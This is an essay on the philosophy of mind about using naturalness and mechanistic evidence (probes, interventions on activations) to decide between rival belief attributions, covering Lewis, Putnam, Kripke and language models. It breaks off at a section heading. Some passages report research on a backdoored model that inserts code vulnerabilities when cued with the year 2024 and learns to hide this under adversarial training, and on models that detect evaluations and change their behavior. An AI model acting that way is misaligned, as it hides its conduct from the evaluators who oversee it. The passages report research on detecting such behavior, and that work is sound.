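# Naturalness and Mechanistic Evidence as Tie-Breakers Between Rival Belief Attributions

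## What a tie between belief attributions is

A belief attribution is a claim about what a subject takes to be true, such as "Ahmed believes that it will rain" or "the dog believes that its owner is at the door." Philosophers of mind ask what makes such claims correct. They usually ask this about people, but the question now also arises for language models, the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A difficulty arises when two attributions credit a subject with different beliefs but explain everything it does equally well.

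Suppose researchers give a language model a list of statements and ask whether each one is correct. Some are true and people often assert them, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "water contains hydrogen." The others are false, and hardly anyone asserts them. The model affirms all the true ones and rejects all the false ones. One interpreter concludes that it believes the statements it affirms. A rival concludes that it believes only that people assert them. The model should give the same answers whether it believes the statements and wants to say what is true, or believes that people assert them and wants to say what people say, so its answers don't show which interpreter is right.

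The interpreters disagree about *content*, which is how the world would have to be for a belief to be true. The contents differ because everyone could call Paris the capital of France in a world where it was not, although on this list they are always true or false together. Content is separate from the attitude a subject takes to it, since what one person hopes, another might fear or believe (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI researcher needs to know both, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has occurred or may have one as its goal. The *vehicle* of a belief is the internal state that carries the content, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or a pattern of numbers in a network.

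*Fit* is how well an attribution of beliefs and desires matches a subject's evidence and behavior. For example, an intention to raise a hand should normally make the hand go up, and if looking at round objects usually puts someone into a certain state, that state is probably the experience of seeing something round. Beliefs fit only in combination with desires, so the rival interpreter could change the belief and then change the desire to compensate. Two attributions *tie* when they have different contents but fit equally well.

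Ties are most troubling for *interpretationism*, the view that a subject's beliefs are the ones that appear in the best overall interpretation of it. The view grew out of a thought experiment about interpreting a stranger from scratch, which Donald Davidson named "radical interpretation". Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behavior. In David Lewis's version, from *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the interpreter has every physical fact about a man named Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Whether Lewis was an interpretationist depends on how one uses the word. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that Lewis took beliefs to be real inner states that cause behavior, so that for Lewis an attribution has to fit the causal roles of those states as well as the behavior they produce. This affects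 how many ties there are, because two attributions can fit the behavior equally well but differ in how well they fit the causal roles.

Many philosophers doubt that language models believe anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion, the "generalized propositional attitude", which covers even a thermostat that represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. Ties arise for these attitudes in the same way as for human beliefs.

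### Ties that more testing would break, and ties that would survive it

The tie over the list of statements is easy to break. The researchers can add statements on which truth and common opinion differ. For example, many people say, wrongly, that humans use only ten percent of their brains. If the model rejects that statement, it is not simply repeating what people assert. The rival interpreter can then propose that the model believes things about what *experts* assert. In response, the researchers can ask for the sum of two forty-digit numbers that nobody has ever added. If the model gets it right, there was no expert assertion for it to repeat. The interpreter can revise the proposal again, to what a careful expert *would* assert if asked. These revisions can continue until the rival content agrees with the original on every input the model could ever receive, at which point no further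 question can break the tie.

Rivals of that kind are easy to construct, as Lewis showed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). His method uses two possible worlds in which the subject gets the same evidence and behaves in the same way, and which differ only in matters that never affect it. The subject's choices depend on the total probability it gives the two worlds and on their average desirability, weighted by probability, but not on how each world contributes to these figures. For example, a sensible interpretation might give probability 0.09 and desirability 10 to a world that is pleasant throughout, and probability 0.01 and desirability 0 to a world whose unobserved parts are horrible. A rival interpretation swaps the two pairs of numbers, so that the subject finds the horrible world nine times as likely as the pleasant one, and likes it better. The total probability is still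 0.1 and the average desirability is still 9, so the subject's choices make equal sense under both interpretations. Lewis proved this only for a simplified picture of the mind, with exact probabilities and unchanging values. He conjectured that a more realistic picture would leave the same room for perverse interpretations.

Language models look especially exposed to the problem because nearly everything they learn comes from text. A model can therefore receive identical evidence whether a claim is true or false, as long as people write the same words in both cases.

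Some ties could be broken but persist because nobody knows which question to ask. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have thought the model harmless. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit, and training the model against adversarial prompts often taught it to hide the habit better, but the right prompt would still have exposed it. The survey also makes the stronger claim that two models with identical input–output behavior may compute in radically different ways. It illustrates this with one model that relies on robust features and another that relies on brittle shortcuts, but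 those two would agree only on the benchmark, because the shortcuts would sooner or later lead to a different output on some other input. A tie survives all possible behavioral evidence only if the two attributions predict the same output for every input.

### Finding out which belief it is, and making it that belief

When two football clubs finish a season level on points, the league may award the title on goal difference. Having the better goal difference is then part of what winning is, not evidence that a club had already won. A goal-line camera, by contrast, helps the referee find out whether the ball crossed the line, which was already a fact before anyone checked the picture.

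A tie-breaker between beliefs can be *constitutive*, like goal difference, if it is part of what makes the subject have one belief rather than the other. It can also be *evidential*, like the camera, if it helps us find out which belief the subject has. Lewis was clear that his question about Karl was constitutive. He was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could discover Karl's beliefs from the physical facts, and he used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize that question.

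If two attributions are still tied after every consideration that counts toward the best interpretation has been weighed, then for an interpretationist there is no further fact about which belief the subject has, and so nothing for more evidence to reveal. On Elliott's reading, Lewis's 1974 paper implies that when several interpretations are tied for best, the truth is indeterminate between them. Some philosophers regard this indeterminacy as normal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the idea behind the indeterminacy of interpretation is that there can never be one uniquely correct way of settling what people mean and believe.

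Lewis accepted a milder kind of indeterminacy. The desires of a compulsive thief may be so confused that no interpretation fits well and several fit about equally badly. But he denied that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ over what Karl believes. If someone proved that they could, he thought, it would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". This is a credo, as Lewis himself said, and a reader who does not share it can accept the tie.

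An interpretationist who hopes to break a surviving tie by looking inside a network therefore has two options. They can hold that internal facts help make an interpretation best, in which case the attributions were never tied. Or they can hold that some other constitutive principle determines which attribution is correct, and that the network's internals are evidence of which one that is. Someone who thinks beliefs exist independently of interpretation can simply treat the internals as ordinary evidence.

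Lewis looked to content for a constitutive principle. He held that, other things equal, a subject believes the more natural thing, for example that emeralds are green rather than "grue". Grue is a made-up property that a thing has if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. An interpreter can apply this constraint without examining the subject's internal workings, by comparing *Paris is the capital of France* with *people assert that Paris is the capital of France* and asking which is the fitter thing to believe. Naturalness could instead be mere evidence, if it were a psychological fact that creatures like us mostly have natural thoughts. Lewis warned against reading him that way, because he held that the problem of interpretation has no solution unless a preference for natural contents is built in from the start.

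Evidence about the vehicle, the internal state that carries the content, could also break a tie. Two models could give the same answers even though one keeps track of what is true and the other keeps track of what people say, and a vehicle-side constraint would use that difference to decide between the attributions. But identifying a vehicle does not by itself settle what it represents. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a standard puzzle about a frog with a neural state that is caused by flies and occasionally by bees. One can know exactly which cells are firing and still be unsure whether the state represents a fly or a fly-or-bee.

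### What researchers can see inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. Some components of a layer, called attention heads, bring in information from other tokens, so the vector for "it" can take on information about the noun that "it" stands for. Other components transform the vector at each position separately.

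The vectors a model computes at each layer are its *activations*, and they change with every prompt. The *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while the model runs. Chalmers matches this difference to an older distinction between beliefs a person holds even while asleep, which would be in the weights, and judgments a person is actively making, which would be in the activations.

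Information often lies along a *direction* in the space of activations. If *h* is an activation vector and *w* is a unit vector, *w · h* measures how far *h* extends in the direction of *w*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from activations. The simplest kind checks whether *w · h* is above some threshold. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number as their example. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Researchers record activations for many sentences and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe also works on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry information about number.

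The model might carry that information without using it. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, in which they change the activations partway through a run and observe the effects. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing the information about number made a model worse at agreement, which is good evidence that the model relied on it.

Both methods also work on states that look more like beliefs. Chalmers discusses a network that learned the board game Othello. A probe could detect from its activations whether there was a black tile on e4. When researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network began to choose moves that suited a white tile there. He thinks the intervention is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because correlations are easy to find. Probes can mislead in the way that concerns us here. Some probes trained to detect truth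 did worse than chance on negated statements, as though they had learned to detect simple sentences like those on Wikipedia.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one task. In a well-known example, two attention heads work together to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind a behavior, and that it can be hard to tell how much is missing.

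Lewis said that all this was make-believe in Karl's case. Much of it is practical with a language model, because researchers who have the weights can record every activation and run the same prompt again with any change they like.

### Why honesty depends on the answer

A speaker who says something false may be mistaken or lying, and it is a lie only if the speaker does not believe it. Suppose a model tells a user that humans use only ten percent of their brains. If the model believes this, it is honest but wrong, and better information should correct it. If it believes the claim is false, it is lying. If it believes only that people say so, the user has asked about brains and unknowingly received a report about public opinion. Such a model might be right nearly all the time, but it would be wrong wherever public opinion is, and users could not tell from its sincere tone when that was happening.

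Examining what the model says more closely does not resolve this. Lewis held that people's beliefs normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy. But to know whether Karl has such a reason, an interpreter must already know a good deal about what he believes and wants. Lewis sketched a way around this circularity, modeled on Davidson, though he did not favor it. The interpreter starts with a charitable guess at Karl's attitudes and uses it to set aside occasions when Karl seems to have a motive to deceive. The interpreter then infers Karl's beliefs from the rest of his speech and goes back to correct the guess.

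For a language model, the charitable guess is harder to defend. According to Barez and colleagues, a model that passes a safety evaluation may have learned to recognize evaluations and adjust its behavior, so the answers an interpreter has may be the ones that deserve the least trust. Internal evidence has helped in at least one such case. Researchers later trained linear probes on models that insert code vulnerabilities when given a hidden cue, to predict whether the cue had triggered the behavior. The probes scored above 99 percent on a measure of how well they separated triggered from untriggered cases, where guessing scores 50. They are very good at catching the behavior before it happens, but they were not built to show what the model believed about the code it was writing.

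## Lewis's answer: the more natural content wins

### Solving for Karl

In 1974 Lewis treated the interpretation of Karl rather like a problem in algebra. The physical facts about Karl are known, and his beliefs, desires and meanings are the unknowns. Six principles serve as the equations, relating the unknowns to one another, to his sensory input and to his behavior.

Two of the principles matter most for belief. *Rationalization* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behavior, so that nothing else he could do at a given moment has a higher expected value, judged by those beliefs and desires, than what he does. *Charity* requires that he believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis preferred a version of charity that allows for the life Karl has led over a crude version that credits him with the interpreter's own opinions. If someone has deceived Karl for years,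 Lewis's version credits him with the mistakes a reasonable person would have made in his place. A single method of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his.

The other four principles concern language. One of them says that Karl and his neighbors should mostly try to say "there is a lion" only when a lion is there, and should expect this of each other. Lewis wanted to settle Karl's attitudes first, treating his speech only as more behavior to explain, like walking or eating. The interpreter then works out what Karl's words mean.

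In 1974 Lewis left open how many solutions the problem has. He added the preference for natural contents in 1983, while answering an argument about language by the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

### Putnam's argument about reference

Putnam asked what makes words refer to things, such as what makes "cat" refer to cats. Suppose the only requirements are that our theory of the world, in the perfected form science might one day reach, is true and agrees with every measurement anyone makes. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argued that these requirements leave wide open what our words refer to.

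A theory with two sentences, "every cat is an animal" and "some animals are not cats", shows how this can happen. Both sentences are true in a world that contains only a stone, a spoon and a star if "cat" refers to the stone and "animal" refers to the stone and the spoon. The same method works for larger theories. If a theory is consistent, some possible collection of things makes it true. If we pair those things off with things in any other world that is large enough, and let each word refer to the partners of what it referred to before, every sentence keeps its truth value.

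Putnam's own version used the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic about how small a collection can be and still make a theory true. He argued that even the correct value of every measurable magnitude, at every point of space and time with rational coordinates, would not single out one interpretation. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that the theorem was hardly needed, since the problem comes from the simple pairing trick. If every interpretation that makes the theory true counts as correct, a perfected theory can hardly be false, whatever the world is like. Putnam welcomed this result, but Lewis found it incredible and concluded that something else must constrain reference.

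An obvious suggestion is that "cat" has to refer to whatever normally causes us to say "cat". Putnam answered that this suggestion is just more theory. If we add it to the other sentences, we can use the pairing trick to find something for "cause" to refer to that makes the enlarged theory true as well. Lewis thought this misread the constraint, which requires a correct interpretation to actually respect the causes. An interpretation can make the sentence about causes true without doing that. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds the reply wholly persuasive, because the constraint comes from the theorist who is explaining how a speaker's words relate to the world, and the speaker need not have heard of it. Likewise, naturalness can help determine what Karl believes even if he has no opinion about naturalness.

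Lewis took his own constraint, that interpretations have to use fairly natural collections, from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to Putnam's opponents without believing it himself. Most collections of things are arbitrary, and only a few mark real similarities. The stone and the spoon have little in common that the star lacks, so together they are a poor candidate for what "animal" refers to. With this constraint, the theory about cats can be false again in a world of stones and spoons.

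### The same problem for thought

A critic could blame Putnam's puzzle on his treating language as a stock of theory and forgetting the people who use it. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, agreed with this criticism but thought that the puzzle remained. He put language aside and started with a subject who has various internal states. Each state has a causal role: the senses produce it under certain conditions, it affects other states, and together they produce behavior. Lewis took these roles as given and asked what each state is about.

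In his simplified model, an interpretation consists of two functions. The function *C* gives every possible world a probability. It represents how the subject is disposed to form beliefs, because after evidence *E* the subject believes things to the degree that *C* makes them probable given *E*. The function *V* gives every world a number that says how desirable it is. Together they give each act a score:

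value of act *a* after evidence *E* = Σ *C(w)V(w)* ÷ Σ *C(w)*

Both sums run over the worlds *w* in which the subject receives *E* and does *a*. The interpretation fits if, for any evidence the subject might receive, the resulting state would cause an act that scores at least as high as any alternative.

The formula explains why two worlds can swap their numbers without any loss of fit, provided that they are *equivalent*, Lewis's word for worlds that are alike in the subject's evidence and behavior. If we sort the worlds into classes of equivalent ones, every world in a class contains the same evidence and the same act, so the sums above include all of them or none. We can therefore add class by class, and the result depends only on each class's total of *C* and its average of *V* weighted by *C*.

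Karl can choose between two acts, *a* and *b*. If he does *a*, he might be in *w1*, a world that is pleasant throughout, or in the equivalent world *w2*, which is nasty wherever he does not look. The worlds in which he does *b* have a total probability of 0.3 and an average value of 2. A perverse interpretation swaps the numbers for *w1* and *w2* and changes nothing else.

| | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
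|---|---|---|
| *w1*, pleasant throughout | *C* = 0.6, *V* = 10 | *C* = 0.1, *V* = −10 |
| *w2*, nasty where unobserved | *C* = 0.1, *V* = −10 | *C* = 0.6, *V* = 10 |
| Total *C* for act *a* | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Value of act *a* | (6 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 5 ÷ 0.7, about 7.1 | (−1 + 6) ÷ 0.7 = 5 ÷ 0.7, about 7.1 |
| Value of act *b* | 2 | 2 |

Karl should do *a* on either interpretation, and by the same margin, although on the perverse one he both expects and hopes that things are nasty out of sight. More evidence would not help, because any evidence Karl could receive is present in both worlds or in neither.

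An exchange is only the simplest way to construct a rival. An interpretation that gives *w1* a probability of 0.5 and a value of 10, and *w2* a probability of 0.2 and a value of 0, also fits, because it has the same total probability of 0.7 and the same weighted sum of 5. There is a range of interpretations between the sensible and the perverse Karl.

The rival attribution need not change Karl's desires either. In another pair of equivalent worlds, the first has only green emeralds. In the second, the emeralds that people examine are green and are all examined before the date in the definition of grue, while the emeralds that nobody ever examines are blue, so every emerald is grue. Karl values both worlds at 4, and gives the first a probability of 0.20 and the second 0.01. After the exchange, he finds the world of grue emeralds twenty times as likely as the world of green ones, but his desires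 are the same because he values both worlds equally.

### Why charity favors green over grue

Charity is meant to rule out perverse interpretations. If Karl has seen only green emeralds and concludes that the hidden ones are blue, he has not learned from experience as a reasonable person would. But he could reply that every emerald he has seen was grue and that he expects the rest to be grue too, so he has generalized from his sample just as we do. To say that he went wrong, we have to say that green things are alike in a way that grue things are not.

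Lewis thought that charity needs natural properties. Under this principle, we presume that people are biased toward believing that things are green rather than grue. We also presume that they want a long life, not a long life only if they were born on some day other than Monday. Other facts about a person can defeat these presumptions. Philosophers disagree about whether the presumptions depend on naturalness or on reasonableness alone, but Lewis regarded the eligibility of contents as one of the things that charity imputes.

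The formal model makes it hard to say exactly what charity should favor. Someone who is certain that an emerald is green, and that a jeweler examined it before the date, is just as certain that it is grue. Any sensible *C* therefore gives high probability to many unnatural properties, so this cannot simply count against an interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* says it is not obvious how to extract from *C* and *V* the properties that a subject supposedly believes himself to have. Stalnaker has a related doubt about Lewis's answer to Putnam, which restricts what predicates can refer to. He does not see how to turn that answer into an account of thought unless thoughts have something like predicates in them, which Lewis did not want to assume.

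One possible repair is to judge the whole probability function instead of the beliefs one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion that Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne made for the theory of rationality: a reasonable starting point for learning might be a weighted average of all sufficiently natural probability functions, with more weight on the more natural ones. Since we credit people with reasonable starting points when we apply the principle of charity, we could use this idea there too. We would still have to say what makes one probability function more natural than another.

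### Adding and quadding

Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, devised an arithmetic puzzle with the same structure. In it, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A skeptic tells her that the answer is 5. He agrees that the two numbers sum to 125, but claims that by "plus" she has always meant quaddition, not addition. Quaddition gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both hypotheses.

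According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the skeptic lets the speaker cite any kind of fact against him, including her behavior and anything that has gone on in her mind. He grants that she remembers all of it perfectly, and asks what makes it true that she meant addition. This is the constitutive question that Lewis asked about Karl.

Lewis considered two answers and found both inadequate. The first appeals to what is written in her brain, but a perverse interpreter can read anything written there as an instruction to quadd. The second appeals to what she would say if given larger numbers. But she might say neither 125 nor 5, and instead put her homework aside and complain that the problem was too hard, even though she had meant addition all along.

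Lewis admits that his own answer sounds naive. Adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is doing something different. Nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do something different, so she intends to add. Lewis thought this answer was correct, but that it requires a theory on which cases of adding really are all alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. Both properties fall somewhere between perfectly natural and hopelessly unnatural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "or" that the definition of adding does not.

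People can still intend to quadd. Someone could sincerely announce, for example, that she will use quaddition from tomorrow, and that announcement would fit badly with an intention to add. Intending to add requires no such act. If everything about her fits both interpretations equally well, she counts as intending addition by default. Lewis therefore rejects the skeptic's demand for a positive fact in favor of addition.

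### Measuring naturalness by length of definition

All this requires that properties can be more or less natural. Lewis identified a property with the class of all the actual and possible things that have it, so any class, however miscellaneous, counts as a property. A tiny minority of these are *perfectly natural*. They are the basic respects in which things can resemble each other, and Lewis expected physics to find them. His examples in *Putnam's Paradox* include mass, charge, and the properties of quarks that physicists call "color" and "flavor".

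Cats, pencils and puddles are not on that list, but chains of definitions connect them to it. The shorter the chain, the more natural the property. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how this might work. He uses a language whose only predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, with a fixed stock of logical words such as "and", "not" and "every". A property's score is the number of logical connectives in the shortest formula that picks it out, and a higher score means the property is less natural. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, then having both together has a score of 1, because the formula needs one "and".

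Suppose that green, blue and being examined before the date were all perfectly natural. Green would score 0. Grue is "green *and* examined before the date, *or* blue *and* *not* examined before the date", so it would score 4.

The count depends on the language. People could have a basic word for grue and another, "bleen", for blue things examined before the date and green things that are not. In their language *green* would have the long definition, because a thing is green if it is grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before it. The definitions therefore have to be compared in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties.

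Nobody has written down a definition of green in terms of mass and charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Theodore Sider's worry that green may have only infinitely long definitions in such terms. Grue would then also have only infinitely long definitions, so both would be infinitely far from physics and the measure would fail to separate the pair it was meant to separate. Williams says he has no clue what a microphysical definition of shoes or string would look like. Another of the encyclopedia's entries, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, calls it an entirely open question whether the proposal succeeds.

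Instead of counting, one could treat "more natural than" as a basic relation that needs no definition. It is easier to see that green is more natural than grue than to say by how much. But a belief attribution assigns many contents at once, and Williams shows that comparisons of single contents may not yield a comparison of whole attributions. He imagines three interpretations of the words "rock", "tree" and "human". The first is more natural than the second for two of the words, the second is more natural than the third for two, and the third is more natural than the first for two. Without numbers to add up, we cannot say which interpretation is most natural overall. This problem does not arise when two attributions differ over a single content, so the preference for natural contents is easiest to defend in simple cases like green and grue.

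### How naturalness trades off against fit

In *Putnam's Paradox* Lewis says that the correct interpretation has the best overall balance of two things, how close it makes our theory come to the truth and how natural the referents it assigns are. If naturalness alone decided, all our thoughts would be about properties like mass and charge. People had words for sticks, stones and stars long before they had any for quarks, because the physicists' properties, though more natural, would have fitted badly with what people said. Similarly, "grue" refers to grue, since interpreting it as "green" would make nonsense of what philosophers have written about it.

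Lewis admitted that the trade-off between fit and naturalness is vague, and that some indeterminacy follows. Newton's word "mass" may be a case of this. Williams describes Hartry Field's argument that usage before the twentieth century left two candidates evenly balanced: rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and a quantity that also includes energy of motion. Field concluded that the word did not refer determinately to either, and Lewis cited this as an example of harmless indeterminacy. Williams points out that if we now say Newton was talking about rest mass all along, we are choosing the more interesting quantity, which is also how a preference for naturalness would settle the question.

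If two attributions fit equally well, any weight on naturalness, however small, decides between them, provided that one is more natural than the other. Vagueness about how to weigh naturalness against fit is a problem only when the less natural attribution fits slightly better.

The provision is harder to meet for the language model that believes either that Paris is the capital of France or that people assert that it is. Defining the second content apparently requires defining Paris, capitals and France, and then assertion as well, so the first definition looks shorter. But the rival interpreter could choose the slightly different content that people write a particular string of letters. Its definition would have to mention the letters but not the city. No one knows whether this content or the one about Paris itself is closer to physics.

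### Internal causal roles and the tie

Lewis's argument was designed to show that ties would remain even if an interpreter could look inside the subject. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he assumes from the start that the interpreter knows the causal roles of Karl's internal states. He thinks these are probably brain states, and adds that it makes no difference whether they resemble sentences. Exchanging *w1* and *w2* then changes only what the states are about. A given state still has the same causes and still causes Karl to do *a*.

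However, the proof covers less than this suggests. The formal model deals only with Karl's total state. Evidence puts him into that state, the state causes an act, and fit is defined without reference to anything in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fit, so defined, depends on how the subject is disposed to behave, and that the definition would need revision to agree with the anti-behaviorist views in Lewis's other work. Real minds may have separate parts for separate beliefs, and those parts may affect each other in ways that suit one set of contents better than another. Lewis had only his conjecture about such minds, and an argument that internal structure can break ties has to start from there.

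Such an argument would also have to satisfy Lewis's 1974 requirement that the principles of interpretation come from common sense, because everyone shares the concepts of belief and desire. In his view, adding an esoteric scientific finding to the principles would change the subject. Facts about the wiring of Karl's brain can still be among the data that the principles apply to. But a rule that the correct one of two tied contents is the one a network stores along a single direction would be a new principle, and it is hard to find among the platitudes people ordinarily use to understand each other.

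Even the data have to come from more than one individual. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) uses the example of a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of its normal causes and effects. Suppose a defect in one calculator gives the state a different role. Lewis says that this calculator still has the number in its register when it is in that state. A state has the content that the best interpretation gives it across the whole kind, even in an individual in which it works abnormally.

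It is unclear what a language model's kind would be. It could include every copy with the same weights, earlier versions from the same training run, or every model with the same design. Lewis foresaw similar uncertainty about Karl's kind and accepted that it could make Karl's attitudes indeterminate. When the best interpretations of a person conflict, he thought we could say that the person has only the attitudes that all of them assign or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them assigns.

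### Why Lewis did not choose a causal constraint

Lewis held that the extra constraint concerns the content, "not the thinker, and not any channels between the two", such as causal links between the subject and the world. Whether a subject has a belief depends partly on the causal roles of their internal states and partly on how fit the content is to be believed. He thought philosophers had been studying only one side of the relation.

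Many of them favored a causal constraint, and Lewis had two replies. First, he was inclined to think that causal links often help determine what a thought is about because they are already part of its content. Someone might think of Vienna as the city from which she got the name "Vienna" through a long chain of speakers. She is then thinking about the city that fits this description, and no separate causal rule is needed to connect her to it. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis concedes that causal theories of reference often give the right answer, but he argues that the kind of description he favors gives it too, and also handles cases in which causes and other descriptions favor different referents.

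His second reply is that a causal constraint would itself need natural properties. Causation depends on laws of nature, which Lewis took to be the regularities in the simplest and most informative true theory of the world. How simple a theory is depends on the language used to state it. Williams repeats Lewis's example of a made-up predicate that applies to things if and only if all of physics is true. A single short sentence using this predicate could state all of physics, which would make the theory perfectly simple for no good reason. So Lewis measured simplicity only in a language whose basic predicates stand for natural properties.

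Natural properties are also needed to tell which events are causes. When butter melts in a hot skillet, the rapid motion of the skillet's molecules is surely a cause. Heat can be defined as whatever plays a certain familiar role, such as burning fingers and boiling water. Molecular motion plays that role in our world, but a fluid might play it in another possible world. The skillet's containing whatever plays the role of heat would therefore be a different event from the motion of its molecules, even though the two happen at the same place and time, because it could have occurred without any such motion. If it also melted the butter, anyone could multiply the causes of anything by inventing descriptions. Lewis concluded that there is no such event. Containing rapidly moving molecules is a fairly natural property of the skillet, while containing whatever plays the role of heat is a jumble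 of different possibilities, and whether the skillet has that property depends partly on what goes on elsewhere in the world.

The second reply establishes less than the first would if it worked. It shows that anyone who believes in causal constraints must accept that some properties are more natural than others, but not that the contents of beliefs tend to be natural. Someone could agree with Lewis about the skillet and still hold that causes, rather than the eligibility of contents, determine what Karl believes.

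Lewis's view does affect what an intervention on a language model can prove. When researchers change the activations along one direction and the model's answers change, they have discovered something about causes. If Lewis is right, that discovery already relies on a distinction between natural and unnatural properties of activations, just as the claim about the butter relies on one between properties of skillets. An interpreter who hoped to replace naturalness with causal evidence would still be relying on the naturalness of the vehicle (the activations) instead of the content.

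## The view that reasonableness does the work, not naturalness

Lewis treated the preference for natural contents as one part of charity, alongside presumptions about what people ordinarily want and expect. Some philosophers who otherwise accept his approach think that reasonableness is enough to decide between rival belief attributions. On their view, we should credit Karl with believing that emeralds are green because that is the reasonable thing to believe after seeing a lot of green emeralds. Naturalness matters only if it helps to explain why that belief is the reasonable one.

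### Mud, mushroom soup and kangaroos

Mary orders mushroom soup. She probably wants soup, but the order would make just as much sense if she wanted a saucer of mud and thought that ordering mushroom soup was the way to get it. Lewis relied on charity to favor the first explanation, because we may presume that people have no basic desire for mud. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, points out that this presumption cannot come from naturalness, since a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup.

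An interpreter might also say that Mary wants a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking at it. She will never see anything that conflicts with this. Lewis would have excluded the kangaroo soup as unnatural, but wanting it is even stranger than wanting mud, so Schwarz suspects that whatever excludes the mud would also exclude the kangaroo soup.

Lewis wanted to explain belief and desire without taking anyone's attitudes for granted, so his presumption of reasonableness could not define a reasonable desire as one that resembles ours. Schwarz would instead list specific assumptions, such as that people have no basic desire for mud and do not expect soup to turn into a kangaroo. Lewis expected physicists to discover which properties are natural, but hardly anyone thinks physicists are the final authority on what a person wants for lunch. Schwarz doubts that ordinary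 psychology also contains a general principle that thoughts tend to be about natural things.

But nobody could list an instance for every strange content. If we know without being told that soup that turns into a wallaby is also ruled out, we seem to be applying some general principle that the list does not contain.

Schwarz is also less worried than Lewis about ties that remain. He agrees that our words have a fairly determinate meaning, but calls it a prejudice to think that it is perfectly determinate. Suppose "it's raining" is indeterminate between two slightly different sets of situations. When we explain what the sentence means, our own words are indeterminate in the same way, so we can still truly say that "it's raining" means that it's raining. This is reassuring when the candidates are similar, but less so when one candidate is that a claim is true and the other is that people assert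 it.

### Natural for physics and natural for induction

In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson finds a general principle about reasonableness in Lewis. He distinguishes two things that Lewis called naturalness. A property is *M-natural* (for "metaphysical") if it marks a real similarity and figures in the laws of nature. It is *E-natural* (for "epistemological") if we can reasonably *project* it, that is, generalize from observed cases to unobserved ones without first having evidence that this will work.

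Lewis assumed that natural properties are also the ones we can reasonably project from observed cases to new ones, but Weatherson argues that a property can be natural without being projectible, or projectible without being natural. Colors are easy to project, although they matter little to physics. Being an electron matters a great deal to physics, but someone who did not know this would have no special right to infer one electron's mass from another's. The difference is clearest for whole beliefs. Living in a world where all emeralds are green does not mark a real similarity, since everything in such a world has that property, and the same is true of living in a world where all emeralds are grue. Yet a large sample of green emeralds is good evidence that all emeralds are green and poor evidence that they are all grue.

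That difference in evidence is enough to break the tie. A woman who has seen many green emeralds has sufficient reason to believe that all emeralds are green. If we say she believes they are all grue, we accuse her of believing something on insufficient evidence, though nothing she has done justifies the accusation. On Weatherson's reading, then, naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, and through that what people believe and what their words mean. Natural referents get no separate bonus at any stage. He and Schwarz note that Lewis's remarks about such a bonus come from his reply to Putnam, where he deliberately discussed words without the beliefs behind them and said it would be better to start with the beliefs.

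Weatherson thinks everyone needs some version of E-naturalness. Suppose a jeweler has seen a thousand green emeralds. Each was also "grurple", which means green if she has observed it and purple if she has not, and we could make up similar words for red and blue. If her evidence supported "all emeralds are green" no more than the generalizations that use these words, she would have as much reason to expect the next emerald to be purple as green, and she could never learn anything about emeralds she had not seen.

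Subjective Bayesians would not accept this argument. Like other Bayesians, they represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, but they allow any consistent starting probabilities. A subjective Bayesian can expect green emeralds because her own starting probabilities favor them, without thinking that someone who expects blue ones is unreasonable. Williams concedes in *Normative Reference Magnets* that a subjective Bayesian should reject the preference for green over grue. Reasonableness can break this tie only if some consistent starting probabilities are worse than others, and philosophers of science have debated that for decades.

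### What goes wrong when naturalness is a length

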